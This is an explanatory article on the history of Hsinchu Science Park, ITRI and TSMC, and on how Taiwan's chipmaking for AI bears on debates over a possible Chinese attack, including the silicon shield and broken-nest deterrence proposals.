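# Hsinchu, its science park and TSMC in the supply of AI chips

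## How Hsinchu became a centre of chipmaking

Hsinchu is a city in north-western Taiwan, about an hour's drive from the capital, Taipei. It had 454,603 residents in June 2023 and, according to UN-Habitat (2024), the highest proportion of young people in the country. Hsinchu County surrounds the city on its landward side, and together they form the Hsinchu area. Hsinchu Science Park, a state-run industrial park where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has its headquarters, straddles the boundary between them. Hsinchu often comes up in arguments about whether China would attack Taiwan because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips for artificial intelligence, many of them in other parts of the island.

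Those arguments use some industry terms. A fab is a chip factory. It works on wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many chips, and companies measure a fab's capacity in wafers a month. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as 5nm, 3nm or 2nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, though it no longer measures the length of anything on the chip. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, and a pure-play foundry sells no chips of its own. Many of its customers are fabless companies, which design and sell chips but own no fab. Nvidia is the best known of them, and its data-centre processors are AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. An accelerator needs a lot of memory very close by. Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips tightly in one unit, and TSMC's main method for AI accelerators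 is called CoWoS.

### The laboratory and the RCA licence

Taiwan had almost no chip industry in the early 1970s. Its electronics firms did assembly work for Western companies, which came for the low wages and duty-free export zones. Sun Yun-suan, the economics minister, wanted Taiwan to move beyond assembly. He had trained as an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal programme that brought electricity to a poor farming region of the United States, and came away believing that a government could lead economic development. In 1973 he merged three state laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). It had 400 employees, ten of them with doctorates, according to a history in the magazine Asterisk. Sun placed it under his own ministry rather than the science council so that it would answer for commercial results.

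A year later ITRI set up an electronics centre, which it soon renamed the Electronics Research and Service Organization (ERSO). ERSO absorbed the foreign technology, ran the first fabs and trained the engineers, then transferred the fabs and engineers to new companies.

The plan came out of a breakfast meeting in Taipei in 1974. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer from the laboratories of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), proposed that Taiwan buy RCA's chip technology, and Sun agreed to spend $10 million on it. RCA's process was old. It made features about 7 microns wide when the leading firms were moving towards 3. But RCA had tested it thoroughly, and it was good enough for electronic watches, a fast-growing market. It was also a low-power type of process called CMOS, which then had about a tenth of the chip market and later took over much of it. Yang Ding-yuan, who led the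 first team of trainees, was later grateful that they had chosen CMOS.

The training probably mattered more than the licence. RCA took 37 Taiwanese engineers into its American plants for up to a year. Different groups studied chip design in New Jersey, process improvement in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment management in Florida. They also learned procurement and cost accounting. *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, a study by the US National Academies, traces almost the whole first generation of Taiwan's chip executives to these engineers.

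ERSO opened a demonstration plant in 1977. Within six months its yield, the share of finished chips that work, had reached 70%, compared with 50% in RCA's own factories and the 17% RCA had guaranteed. Robert Tsao, one of the 37, credited new equipment and staff who were almost too well qualified for factory work. But the chips were easy to make, and Morris Chang, who later ran ITRI, pointed out that RCA was not a first-tier chip company. He said that Taiwan fell further behind Intel and Texas Instruments after the transfer because a laboratory without real sales could not keep up.

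### UMC, TSMC and the pure-play foundry

ITRI responded by starting a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), in 1980. Private investors were unwilling to invest, so the government took a 44% stake and pressed banks to invest too. ERSO transferred equipment and 31 staff to UMC. ITRI designed the company's masks (the stencils that carry a circuit pattern on to the wafer) and found its first customer, a local watchmaker. The science park opened on 15 December 1980, and UMC built its first fab there. By 1985 UMC was the most profitable company in Taiwan.

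By then ERSO was also helping small firms to design chips. It opened a computer-aided design centre in 1985 and gave design software to nine universities. These designers had hardly anywhere in Taiwan to get their chips made. Around 1984 the premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, had asked Chang, who had spent some 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI and turn its research into business. Chang's solution to the designers' problem was a factory that would make chips for any company and sell none of its own.

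Others contributed to Chang's idea. The American computer scientist Carver Mead had been arguing that chip design could separate from manufacture, much as writing had separated from printing, and had visited Taiwan to make the case. Chintay Shih, a later head of ITRI, credited "everybody's brainstorming". Most of the industry thought the idea could never be profitable. Chang also liked it as a defence against patent disputes, because Taiwan owned few patents and most disputes were about circuit designs, which made manufacturing the safest part of the business.

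TSMC began in 1987 with a fab that ERSO had already built and about 130 ERSO engineers. Tsao, who by then ran the rival chipmaker UMC, called this a free foundry. By his account, ITRI spent $100 million on the plant, leased it to TSMC for $2 million and then gave TSMC a $7 million subsidy. The Dutch electronics company Philips was the main private investor, but the size of its stake is unclear. The National Academies study gives 26.6%, though its list of shareholders adds up to only about 86%. Genda Hu, a TSMC vice-president, said almost 35% in a talk included in the National Research Council's *The Taiwanese Approach* (2003). Philips's other help may have mattered more than its money. It licensed its manufacturing process to TSMC and bought its chips, which drew the attention of other large customers. Its patent agreements also protected TSMC from lawsuits in the early years.

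A chip designer without a fab used to rent spare capacity from a company that sold its own chips. The designer had to show its design to a likely competitor and wait whenever that competitor was busy. The pure-play foundry model worked because such a foundry has no products of its own to favour, so customers can trust it with their best work.

A fab costs nearly as much to run half-empty as full, and one small designer could never fill it. A foundry pools the orders of many designers and spreads the cost among them. This removed the largest barrier to starting a chip company, and by 2000, Hu reported, Taiwan had 127 design houses without fabs and 21 companies with them.

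Foundries also improve with volume, because each batch of wafers reveals faults that engineers can trace and fix. The foundry with the most wafers therefore tends to improve its yield fastest. TSMC's customers helped it improve too. The American firm VLSI Technology gave TSMC manufacturing technology because TSMC could not otherwise have made VLSI's chips, and constantly switching between different designs gave TSMC practice. Better yields lower costs and bring more orders, which bring more practice. UMC saw TSMC's success and turned itself into a foundry in the mid-1990s. But this cycle of better yields and more orders favours whichever foundry is already ahead, which partly explains why one company now makes most of the world's AI accelerators.

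### How the park drew engineers

Li Kuo-ting, the official behind the park, set out to copy Silicon Valley. He took advice from Frederick Terman, the Stanford dean who had started the university's research park, and chose a site next to ITRI and two technical universities, National Tsing Hua and National Chiao Tung. Companies in the park got low-interest loans and tariff relief on imports. Chip companies could also deduct the full cost of their equipment in their first five years, according to a conference talk by Chien-Yuan Lin of National Taiwan University. The central government owned the land and leased it to companies, so it could decide which ones stayed.

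Taiwan had too few experienced engineers, and many of the best were in California with children at American schools. To attract them, the park offered housing, clinics and a bilingual school. By 2001 an estimated 4,292 engineers had come back from abroad to work there. Employment at the park rose from 19,000 in 1989 to 83,000 in 1999, and over its first two decades its tenants went from mostly American companies to more than 80% Taiwanese ones. The city benefited less than one might expect. Lin called the traffic "terrible" and said the central government ran the park while the local government had to deal with its wastewater.

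ITRI supplied the other engineers. Young men in Taiwan owed military service, and graduates could fulfil this duty by working for four years at ITRI, which took about 400 of the best each year. ITRI then encouraged staff to leave, with a target, according to Asterisk, of 15% turnover a year. The reasoning was that much of what chip engineers know is hard to write down and spreads only when they change jobs. About 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers in the park's companies had once worked at ITRI.

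The National Academies study describes the same turnover, which it puts at about 10% on average, as a constant problem for ITRI's management. Both descriptions can be right, since they fit different decades. An engineer who left for UMC in 1985 took ITRI's knowledge to a nearby company, but by 2011 ITRI's chairman was complaining about recruiters from mainland China, whose hires would take that knowledge out of Taiwan.

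The value of this closeness is harder to measure. The study cites an estimate that firms inside the park were 66% more productive than firms outside. But the park selected high-technology companies with expensive equipment, which would have looked productive anywhere, so the figure doesn't show the effect of proximity. The anecdotes are more persuasive. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both Hsinchu and Silicon Valley, found that a Taiwanese engineer stuck on a technical problem might well phone an old classmate in the middle of the night.

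### The quarrel with industry, and the credit due to policy

ITRI's companies eventually turned against it. In 1990 it began a programme to develop a much finer process for memory chips, and the chairman of UMC, which had itself begun as a subsidised ITRI venture, objected that the laboratory was about to create another subsidised competitor. Firms also argued that their own research had overtaken ITRI's. Asterisk reports that in 1993 the economics ministry cancelled the guaranteed annual budget ITRI had received since its founding, while the National Academies study says the legislature halved the budget in 1994. By Hu's figures, government spending on chip research fell by about a third, from NT$2.16 billion in 1994 to NT$1.41 billion in 1995. The disputed programme became Vanguard, the last big chipmaker to come out of ITRI, in 1994. By 1999 government research money was equal to only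 6.5% of what the industry itself spent, down from 45% five years earlier.

Patrick Windham, the consultant who introduced Hu and Lin, gave most of the credit for Taiwan's rise to entrepreneurs and the rest to well-timed policy. The order in which money arrived suggests that policy deserves more credit for the early years. Private investors refused to back UMC in 1980, and most were still unwilling to invest when TSMC was founded in 1987, so the government had to go to Philips. The government carried the risk until investors had seen that chip companies could succeed. Nine months after TSMC's founding, a third company, Winbond, raised its money without the state, though it drew most of its first staff from ERSO. After that, a new firm appeared almost every year.

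It is much less clear that the planners knew which industries would succeed. In 1982 the government, advised by the same kind of expert panel, also made biotechnology a priority, and thirty years later the National Academies study found only modest results. Little has changed since. The park's administration counted 152 biomedical firms by 2024, with combined revenue of NT$20.9 billion (游, 曹 and colleagues, 2025, *竹科管理局赴日本東京參訪Medical Japan及公共建設*). This is less than 2% of the park's total. Asterisk also concedes that other East Asian economies grew rich in the same decades without an ITRI, and that conscription gave the institute a supply of talent few countries could copy. ITRI deliberately built the workforce and the first two companies, but CMOS and the foundry model were gambles that succeeded.

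### The cluster today

The park outgrew its first site long ago and now has six: the original one in Hsinchu, a biomedical site at Zhubei in Hsinchu County, Zhunan and Tongluo in Miaoli County to the south, Longtan in the city of Taoyuan to the north, and Yilan on the other side of the island. Statistics for "Hsinchu Science Park" therefore include factories well outside the Hsinchu area. The workforce had reached 139,416 by 2010, and AmCham Taiwan's *What are Taiwan's Science Parks?* (2019) counted more than 530 companies across the six sites. Chipmaking has stayed in the park, while production of telecommunications equipment, common in the first decade, has mostly moved to China, and flat-panel displays peaked around 2008.

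They are doing well. The park's companies took NT$1.38 trillion (about $44 billion) in the first ten months of 2025, up 10% on the year before, according to Wang (2025), in *Park revenue hits NT$1.38 trillion, up 10.31% this year*. In the first half of 2026 they took NT$1.12 trillion, up 36%, the fastest growth of Taiwan's three big science parks. The totals, in Newtalk's *AI動能強勁 科學園區上半年營收3.54兆元創同期新高* (2026), also show how far the industry has spread:

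| Science park | Revenue, first half of 2026 (NT$ trillion) | Share of the three | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 1.12 | 32% | 36.0% |
| Central Taiwan | 0.65 | 18% | 20.6% |
| Southern Taiwan | 1.77 | 50% | 28.6% |

Hsinchu is the oldest of the three and no longer the largest. The southern park, where TSMC also has fabs, earns half the money.

Chuang (2026), in *Hsinchu Science Park draws new semiconductor service investments*, reported in June that the big foundries are running short of land in Hsinchu, while firms that test chips or develop materials and equipment for them keep arriving. One such project is an NT$800 million branch of Winstek, approved in July 2025, to develop tests for the stacked and side-by-side chips used in AI computing (Chen and Wang, 2025, *Taiwan govt backs US$63 million in Hsinchu science park investments*). New land is mostly at the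 edges. TSMC's local 2nm factory is at Baoshan, in the county, and in September 2026 the government approved a 104-hectare extension at Longtan that it expects to create about 4,500 jobs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Longtan Science Park expansion approved, expected to create 4,500 jobs* (2026).

UMC is still in the park, but it stopped pursuing the newest nodes in 2018 and does not make leading AI accelerators. It supplies supporting parts for AI hardware, such as power-management chips and silicon interposers, which carry the fine wiring between processor and memory inside an advanced package. MediaTek, which UMC spun off as a design company in 1997, is more directly involved in AI processors. It is fabless and became known for its phone processors. It worked with Nvidia on the GB10, the processor in a desktop AI computer that went on sale in 2025, and also designs custom AI chips for cloud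 companies. Younger firms are also trying to enter the AI chip market. The start-up platform FINDIT lists Neuchips, a designer of AI accelerators that grew out of National Tsing Hua University and hired more than 80% of its team from leading chip companies.

ITRI no longer leads Taiwan's chip technology. Asterisk describes it as mainly a provider of services to firms, which somewhat understates its role. ITRI filed 328 invention patent applications in 2025, down from 356 the year before but still the fourth most of any Taiwanese applicant, according to the island's patent office, TIPO (2026). Around 2012 it had 5,728 staff and a budget of about $600 million, half of it from the government, and it let companies test new products on its pilot production lines before committing to a factory.

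The two universities remain the main local source of engineers. Chiao Tung merged with a medical university in 2021 to become National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU). In the same year a new law allowed universities to open graduate schools with money from industry. Under it, Tsing Hua (NTHU) set up a College of Semiconductor Research, and NYCU set up an Industry Academia Innovation School that covers chips and AI. NTHU also runs its own 20-hectare science park, with 13 research centres that it shares with companies (National Tsing Hua University, *University Science Park*). NYCU is planning a semiconductor park in Japan with the property company Mitsui Fudosan and will help to train engineers there.

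There have never been enough graduates. Hu warned around 2000 that TSMC could not keep up its growth without more of them. In 2005 an executive at the display maker AU Optronics said that NTHU, Chiao Tung and National Taiwan University together produced 3,000 to 4,000 a year. An ITRI study from the same year estimated that chip companies would need 37,500 new skilled workers over three years and that Taiwan's schools and universities could supply 21,800. The new graduate schools are one attempt to close that gap, and demand is not going to ease soon. In September 2026 Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of the science parks, said that customers' orders would exceed what the industry could make until the end of 2027.

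## Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it from attack? The main views

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The island governs itself and lies about 130 km from the Chinese coast at the nearest point. It relies on American support, but the United States has had no formal commitment to fight for it since their defence treaty ended in 1979. Since about 2000, some writers and politicians have argued that Taiwan's technology industry helps to keep the peace, an idea they call the silicon shield. Others think chips make little difference to China's decision on whether to attack, or that they put Taiwan and the United States in more danger.

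Most of these arguments are about TSMC or Taiwan as a whole, and Hsinchu figures in them mainly because of its location. Taipei Times (2022) reported that TSMC's headquarters and the fabs around it are just 12 km from the coast, and most of the company's fabs are close to beaches where military strategists think Chinese troops might land.

### The silicon shield

Craig Addison, a former editor of the magazine Electronic Business Asia, set out the idea in a September 2000 newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), shortly before his book on the subject came out. Taiwan was then the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, so the article was as much about computer makers such as Acer and Quanta as about TSMC.

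The shield is supposed to work in two ways. One is that China's own economy would suffer if a war stopped Taiwan's exports. Hsieh (2019) lists this among the book's arguments, but the article hardly develops it. Addison predicted that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off American, Japanese and European technology companies, but never explained what China would lose. He thought President Jiang Zemin would care because Jiang had once been minister of electronics and had a son in the chip business.

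Addison was much more explicit about the other mechanism, which is that chips give the United States a reason to intervene. In 1996 China test-fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait before an election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison saw the deployment as a warning against any action that might disrupt the island's exports. He compared a future intervention to the Gulf War, which he thought the United States had fought more for Kuwait's oil than for its people. Japan would have to support any American action, and he expected it to because Japanese companies had moved much of their chip and laptop production to Taiwanese contractors.

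Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, took up the idea in a 2021 essay for Foreign Affairs, as part of a broader argument that other countries had a stake in Taiwan. Chin reported in *Taiwan determined to defend itself* that she described the island as a liberal democracy on the front line of a clash of ideologies and warned of "catastrophic consequences" if it fell. Her government was not entirely comfortable with the metaphor, and one ministry played it down, preferring to speak of Taiwan's important position in the global supply chain.

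In 2026, defenders of the shield argument rely on joint investment. Under a trade agreement signed that January, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, such business ties could reinforce the shield. This differs considerably from Addison's argument, which depended on the factories being in Taiwan, where a war would stop them.

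David Feith, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a Taipei conference in June that America would rely on Taiwan's hardware makers for many years, but he wanted Taiwan to spend more on its armed forces (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). In his view, deterrence has to protect the chip industry.

Both mechanisms have weaknesses. The threat of losing Taiwan's chips can deter China only while China can still buy them. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that export controls which cut China off completely from advanced chips could leave it with "nothing to lose" by invading. American intervention may not depend on chips, since the United States was protecting Taiwan long before the island made them. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait in 1950, when Taiwan was a dictatorship. Another commentator in the Taipei Times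 (2025) argued that Taiwan would matter to American strategy even if its economy were the size of Guam's.

The comparison with Kuwait also fails, because Kuwait's oil was still in the ground after the war. A war to save TSMC's fabs would be fought around them and could leave the world without their chips even if the United States won.

The long peace since 2000 is also weak evidence that the chip industry shields Taiwan. McKinney and Harris (2024), in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, point out that China used to have several sufficient reasons not to attack, including a lack of forces for a quick conquest. Peace could therefore have held even if the shield had no effect. Belief in the shield may even have done harm. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) that this belief has probably contributed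 to Taiwan's low defence spending.

### Chips hardly affect Beijing's choice

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the New York Times that semiconductors would neither lead China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from doing so. The Taipei Times (2023) quoted the remark with approval.

Sherry Hsiao made the fuller case in September 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Her premise is that China's claim is national and political, so its leaders would want Taiwan even if it offered no economic benefit. They treated unification as part of the country's "great rejuvenation" long before large language models existed, and President Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it.

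Hsiao also points to a rule that Chinese regulators are considering, which would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC. She argues that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its fabs, it would be odd to prepare Chinese companies to do without them. This evidence is suggestive, but the rule is only a proposal, and American controls already limit what TSMC can make for Chinese customers, so China may be preparing for a loss it expects anyway.

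Hsiao thinks AI has changed Taiwan's importance mainly for the United States. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform depends on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first chip, Jalapeño. Hsiao wants American officials to use this dependence to make a business case for stability, both in Beijing and at home. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with her premise, because a business case would not persuade a government that ignored economic benefit.

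Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders weigh costs. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that Taiwan might return in a hundred years, and that he would not want it then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, who wrote about the deterrence gap, cite this exchange as a sign that China can hold firmly to its claim while being flexible about when to pursue it. China also wants economic growth and stability at home, and a war could damage both. Hsiao may therefore be right about why China wants Taiwan, but chips could still affect when it acts.

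Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) give a stronger reply in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They agree that politics will dominate China's decision, but they think the AI race could add a reason to attack. American companies lead in AI partly because they can buy chips from Taiwan that China can't. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, a war would offer them both control of Taiwan and an end to America's supply of Taiwanese chips.

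Hsiao's evidence of a rule against overseas foundries suggests that China isn't planning to use TSMC's fabs, but not that it would mind if they stopped working. The less Chinese companies depend on Taiwan, the more one-sided the damage from a war becomes.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are cautious about how likely this is, citing China's weak economy, doubts about its army's readiness and the possibility that its leaders consider talk of human-level AI overblown. Their scenario also requires China to be falling hopelessly behind in AI. Hsiao reports that the gap appeared to narrow after May 2026, especially with the Chinese start-up Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July. As long as the gap keeps narrowing, Chinese leaders have less reason to take such a risk.

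### The supply chain behind TSMC

The political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten argued in *The Chain of Peace* (June 2026) that TSMC deters an attack only because it can't make chips alone, and that the shield's defenders focus on the wrong thing.

They note that trade often fails to prevent war. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its energy trade with Europe, then sold the energy elsewhere. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because whoever held the territory got the oil. If TSMC made its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, it would resemble an oil field, and China could capture the fabs, run them and immediately catch up with the technological frontier.

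TSMC depends on many foreign suppliers. Design software comes from the United States, South Korea and Europe, and speciality chemicals come from Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips. Pham and Scholten call each such supplier a chokepoint, meaning that one firm or country controls a step that others can't readily replace. An invader that captured the machines would lose access to the companies that supply and maintain them.

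*Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) describes reports from May 2024 that ASML had put a remote kill switch in its EUV machines, and that the Dutch government had tested the idea in simulations of an invasion. An occupier of Hsinchu would also need thousands of engineers to cooperate, because much of their knowledge is unwritten.

Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a silicon testudo, after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. The formation protects the soldiers only while each one stays in place. They worry that American policy is breaking up the arrangement. Export controls push China to develop its own machines and software, and once it has them, it has less to lose from a war. If the United States rebuilt the whole supply chain at home, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. They recommend keeping export controls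 narrow, setting clear conditions for lifting them, and spreading production among allies.

The article is based on their study *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), in the Review of International Political Economy. The study examines which international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, coding each crisis for a set of conditions and looking for combinations that go with escalation or restraint. It found that trade in complex supply chains was pacifying on the whole, and a case study applies the argument to chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

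The method finds patterns across cases but doesn't produce an effect size in the usual statistical sense, so it can't measure how much a chokepoint such as ASML lowers the probability of war. Supply chains as complicated as the one for chips are also recent, so few past crises can have put one at risk. The evidence supports the general idea better than it supports a forecast about Taiwan.

The main problem with the argument is that it covers China seizing the fabs for its own use but leaves out China cutting off other countries' supply. A fab that won't run under Chinese occupation won't supply Nvidia either. If China wanted to slow American AI, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear, ASML's kill switch would help it do so.

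Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, raise the possibility that China might also gain control without fighting. Foreign suppliers would then have to decide whether to keep serving undamaged fabs with many customers' orders still to fill. Pham and Scholten accept that China could use a blockade or political pressure, and expect countries that need Taiwan's chips to respond together. They also say that American tariff threats have strained the alliance that would have to respond.

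They acknowledge that their advice to keep China inside the supply chain assumes the danger of war is spread over decades. Someone who expects an attack within a few years might reasonably prefer the technological lead that export controls are meant to provide.

### The industry as a danger

Lyle Goldstein, who opposes American military intervention over Taiwan, thinks the island's chip industry could draw the United States into a war. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's investment of about $250 billion in ten American plants but fears that it may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure military protection. He argues that China has nuclear weapons and cares far more about Taiwan than Americans do, and that most Americans have too little at stake in the island's fabs to justify the risk of war.

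But ruling out a war over chips could make one more likely, because an invasion would look less risky to Chinese leaders if they believed the United States would stay out. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to McKinney and Harris in The National Interest, notes that in 1950 vague statements by Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, helped persuade North Korea that America had abandoned the South. Goldstein could answer that America should not bluff about a war it doesn't want to fight, but he would then need another way to deter China.

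In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that the United States could no longer count on stopping an invasion. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to take the island in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore proposed replacing deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, with deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that even a successful attack will do it more harm than good.

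The "broken nest" strategy is named after a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole under a broken nest. Under this proposal, Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps with a mechanism triggered automatically. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers and lead an embargo on chips for China. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at China's own fabs, including one in Shanghai owned by SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which used a similar threat to destroy its own iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

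They did not think the threat would be enough on its own. Their plan also included armed resistance in Taiwan, economic sanctions and a signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons. In return for China's restraint, the United States would state clearly that it would not support formal independence for Taiwan. Kumar writes that a US Army journal has advocated bombing TSMC's fabs. If he means this article, he has changed the proposal considerably, because the article proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own factories so that nobody would have to destroy them.

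Critics writing in The National Interest raise serious objections to this plan. Deterrence normally threatens the enemy's property, but the plan starts with Taiwan's own. Once an invasion had begun, the threat would already have failed, and blowing up the fabs would ruin the island's economy and cut off chips that its missiles need. China might welcome the loss of TSMC. The critics also doubt that attacking SMIC's civilian factories would be legal, and they think an embargo would hurt China with less damage to Taiwan.

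The automatic trigger is meant to make the threat credible, but a false alarm or a minor clash could set it off and destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry. If Pham and Scholten are right that captured fabs would be useless to China, Taiwan would also gain little by blowing them up.

McKinney and Harris concede that Taiwanese people would have "grave concerns", but argue that a war between great powers would do far more damage. The 2025 commentator in the Taipei Times raised a Taiwanese objection to the whole way of thinking, complaining that talk of a silicon shield unfairly portrays Taiwanese people as holding the world hostage for its electronics. The broken nest would make such hostage-taking government policy.

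### If half of leading-edge production moved abroad

Suppose that TSMC and its competitors moved half of the world's leading-edge production out of Taiwan, mostly to the United States. The four views lead to different predictions, and the fourth splits in two:

| View | Effect of the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon shield | Attack becomes more likely | A war would disrupt less of the world's supply, so the United States has less reason to intervene |
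| Chips hardly affect Beijing's choice | China's wish to take Taiwan stays the same | The claim is political, though American interest in the island may fall |
| Wider supply chain | Little change if the new fabs still need foreign inputs | A captured fab remains useless, but an American chain that needed nobody else would weaken deterrence |
| Silicon trap | The United States could become more entangled | American jobs and investment would create new ties to TSMC |
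| Broken nest | The threat becomes weaker but more believable | Destroying the remaining fabs would do less harm to everyone, including China |

The clearest disagreement is over how making chips in the United States would affect its commitment to Taiwan. Pham and Scholten expect a country that can make its own chips to care less about Taiwan's, while Goldstein fears that TSMC's American plants will draw the United States closer to Taiwan. Both effects could occur together, and nobody has shown which would be larger. The first worry is the common one in Taiwan. Roger Chifeng Liu (2026) reports in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that critics there fear losing the shield if too much advanced production and research goes abroad, and that senior science officials want to keep the newest research at home.

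The effect of moving production out of Taiwan would depend largely on which steps moved. Feith said in June that wafers made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. If that remained true, a blockade of the island would stop the finished chips even if half of production had moved abroad.

An attack might be more likely while chip production is moving overseas than after the move. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see American dependence on Taiwan as an opportunity for China that shrinks as overseas fabs grow. A Chinese government that wanted to cut off American AI would have to act before those fabs could replace Taiwan's. This reverses the shield argument's long-run prediction, because a completed move would remove one motive for attack.

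These predictions depend on two questions of fact. The first is how fully and how quickly other places could replace Taiwan's production, which determines how much a war would harm the United States and how long any window stays open. The second is whether China can do without that production, either by making its own chips or by getting them some other way. If it can, neither the threat of losing TSMC nor the uselessness of captured fabs will do much to deter it.

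## How far AI chip supply depends on Hsinchu

TSMC runs its business and develops its manufacturing technology in Hsinchu, but makes most of its AI chips in Tainan, about 200 km to the south. An earthquake in Hsinchu would therefore disrupt the supply of AI chips much less than a blockade of the whole island would.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs its Blackwell accelerators in California. TSMC makes the processors on a 4nm process, which it counts as part of its 5nm family, according to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. Its 5nm fabs in Taiwan are in Tainan, and since 2025 it has also made Blackwell wafers in Arizona. A Blackwell unit contains two large processor chips and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, whose chips are layered to move data faster. Much of this memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea.

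TSMC then joins the processors and memory using CoWoS, which places them side by side on an interposer. CoWoS-L, the version for the largest products, embeds small pieces of silicon in the interposer where the wiring must be densest. TSMC expanded its packaging plants in Chiayi and Tainan in 2025. It also packages chips at Zhunan and Longtan, which are part of Hsinchu Science Park but outside the Hsinchu area.

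Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Quanta and Wistron build the finished units into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Wistron makes some of the circuit boards in Hsinchu County, so the area has a part in this last step. Nvidia's newer Rubin processors use TSMC's 3nm process, which the company also runs in Tainan.

Nvidia's competitors depend on TSMC too. TSMC makes AMD's Instinct MI300 accelerators with its 5nm family of processes, and it makes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in October that almost every AI company was working with TSMC. TSMC's official 40% share of the foundry industry in 2025 understates this dependence, because TSMC's definition of the industry includes packaging, testing and companies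 that make their own chips.

Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC. Samsung has advanced fabs in South Korea and a contract to make AI chips for Tesla in Texas, and Intel offers its newest process to outside customers from Arizona. When an analyst asked about both on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied that choosing a foundry was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and that it took about five years to understand a new technology, run test chips and build up production. Wei has an obvious interest in customers believing this, but each foundry's process does have its own design rules, so Nvidia can't send an existing Blackwell design to Samsung without reworking it.

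Packaging may be easier to replace. Wei said that TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's rival to CoWoS. TSMC gains from this competition because customers who can get chips packaged elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC.

### What TSMC makes in Hsinchu and elsewhere

TSMC makes chips on its newest nodes in Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Tainan. It lists Fab 20, its 2nm factory at Baoshan, in Hsinchu Science Park, and Fab 22 in the southern city of Kaohsiung. Wei confirmed on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that both sites make 2nm chips, while Tainan makes 3nm chips and is converting some of its 5nm equipment to 3nm.

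| Place | Main TSMC facilities |
|---|---|
| Hsinchu area | Headquarters, Global R&D Center, 2nm at Fab 20, older nodes |
| Kaohsiung | 2nm at Fab 22 |
| Tainan | 3nm and 5nm at Fab 18, older nodes, packaging |
| Taichung | 7nm and older nodes, 1.4nm fab under construction |
| Chiayi | Packaging |
| Arizona | 4nm, with 3nm due in 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older nodes, with 3nm due in 2028 |

Even TSMC's 2nm chip production was centred on Kaohsiung rather than Hsinchu when volume production began in late 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025).

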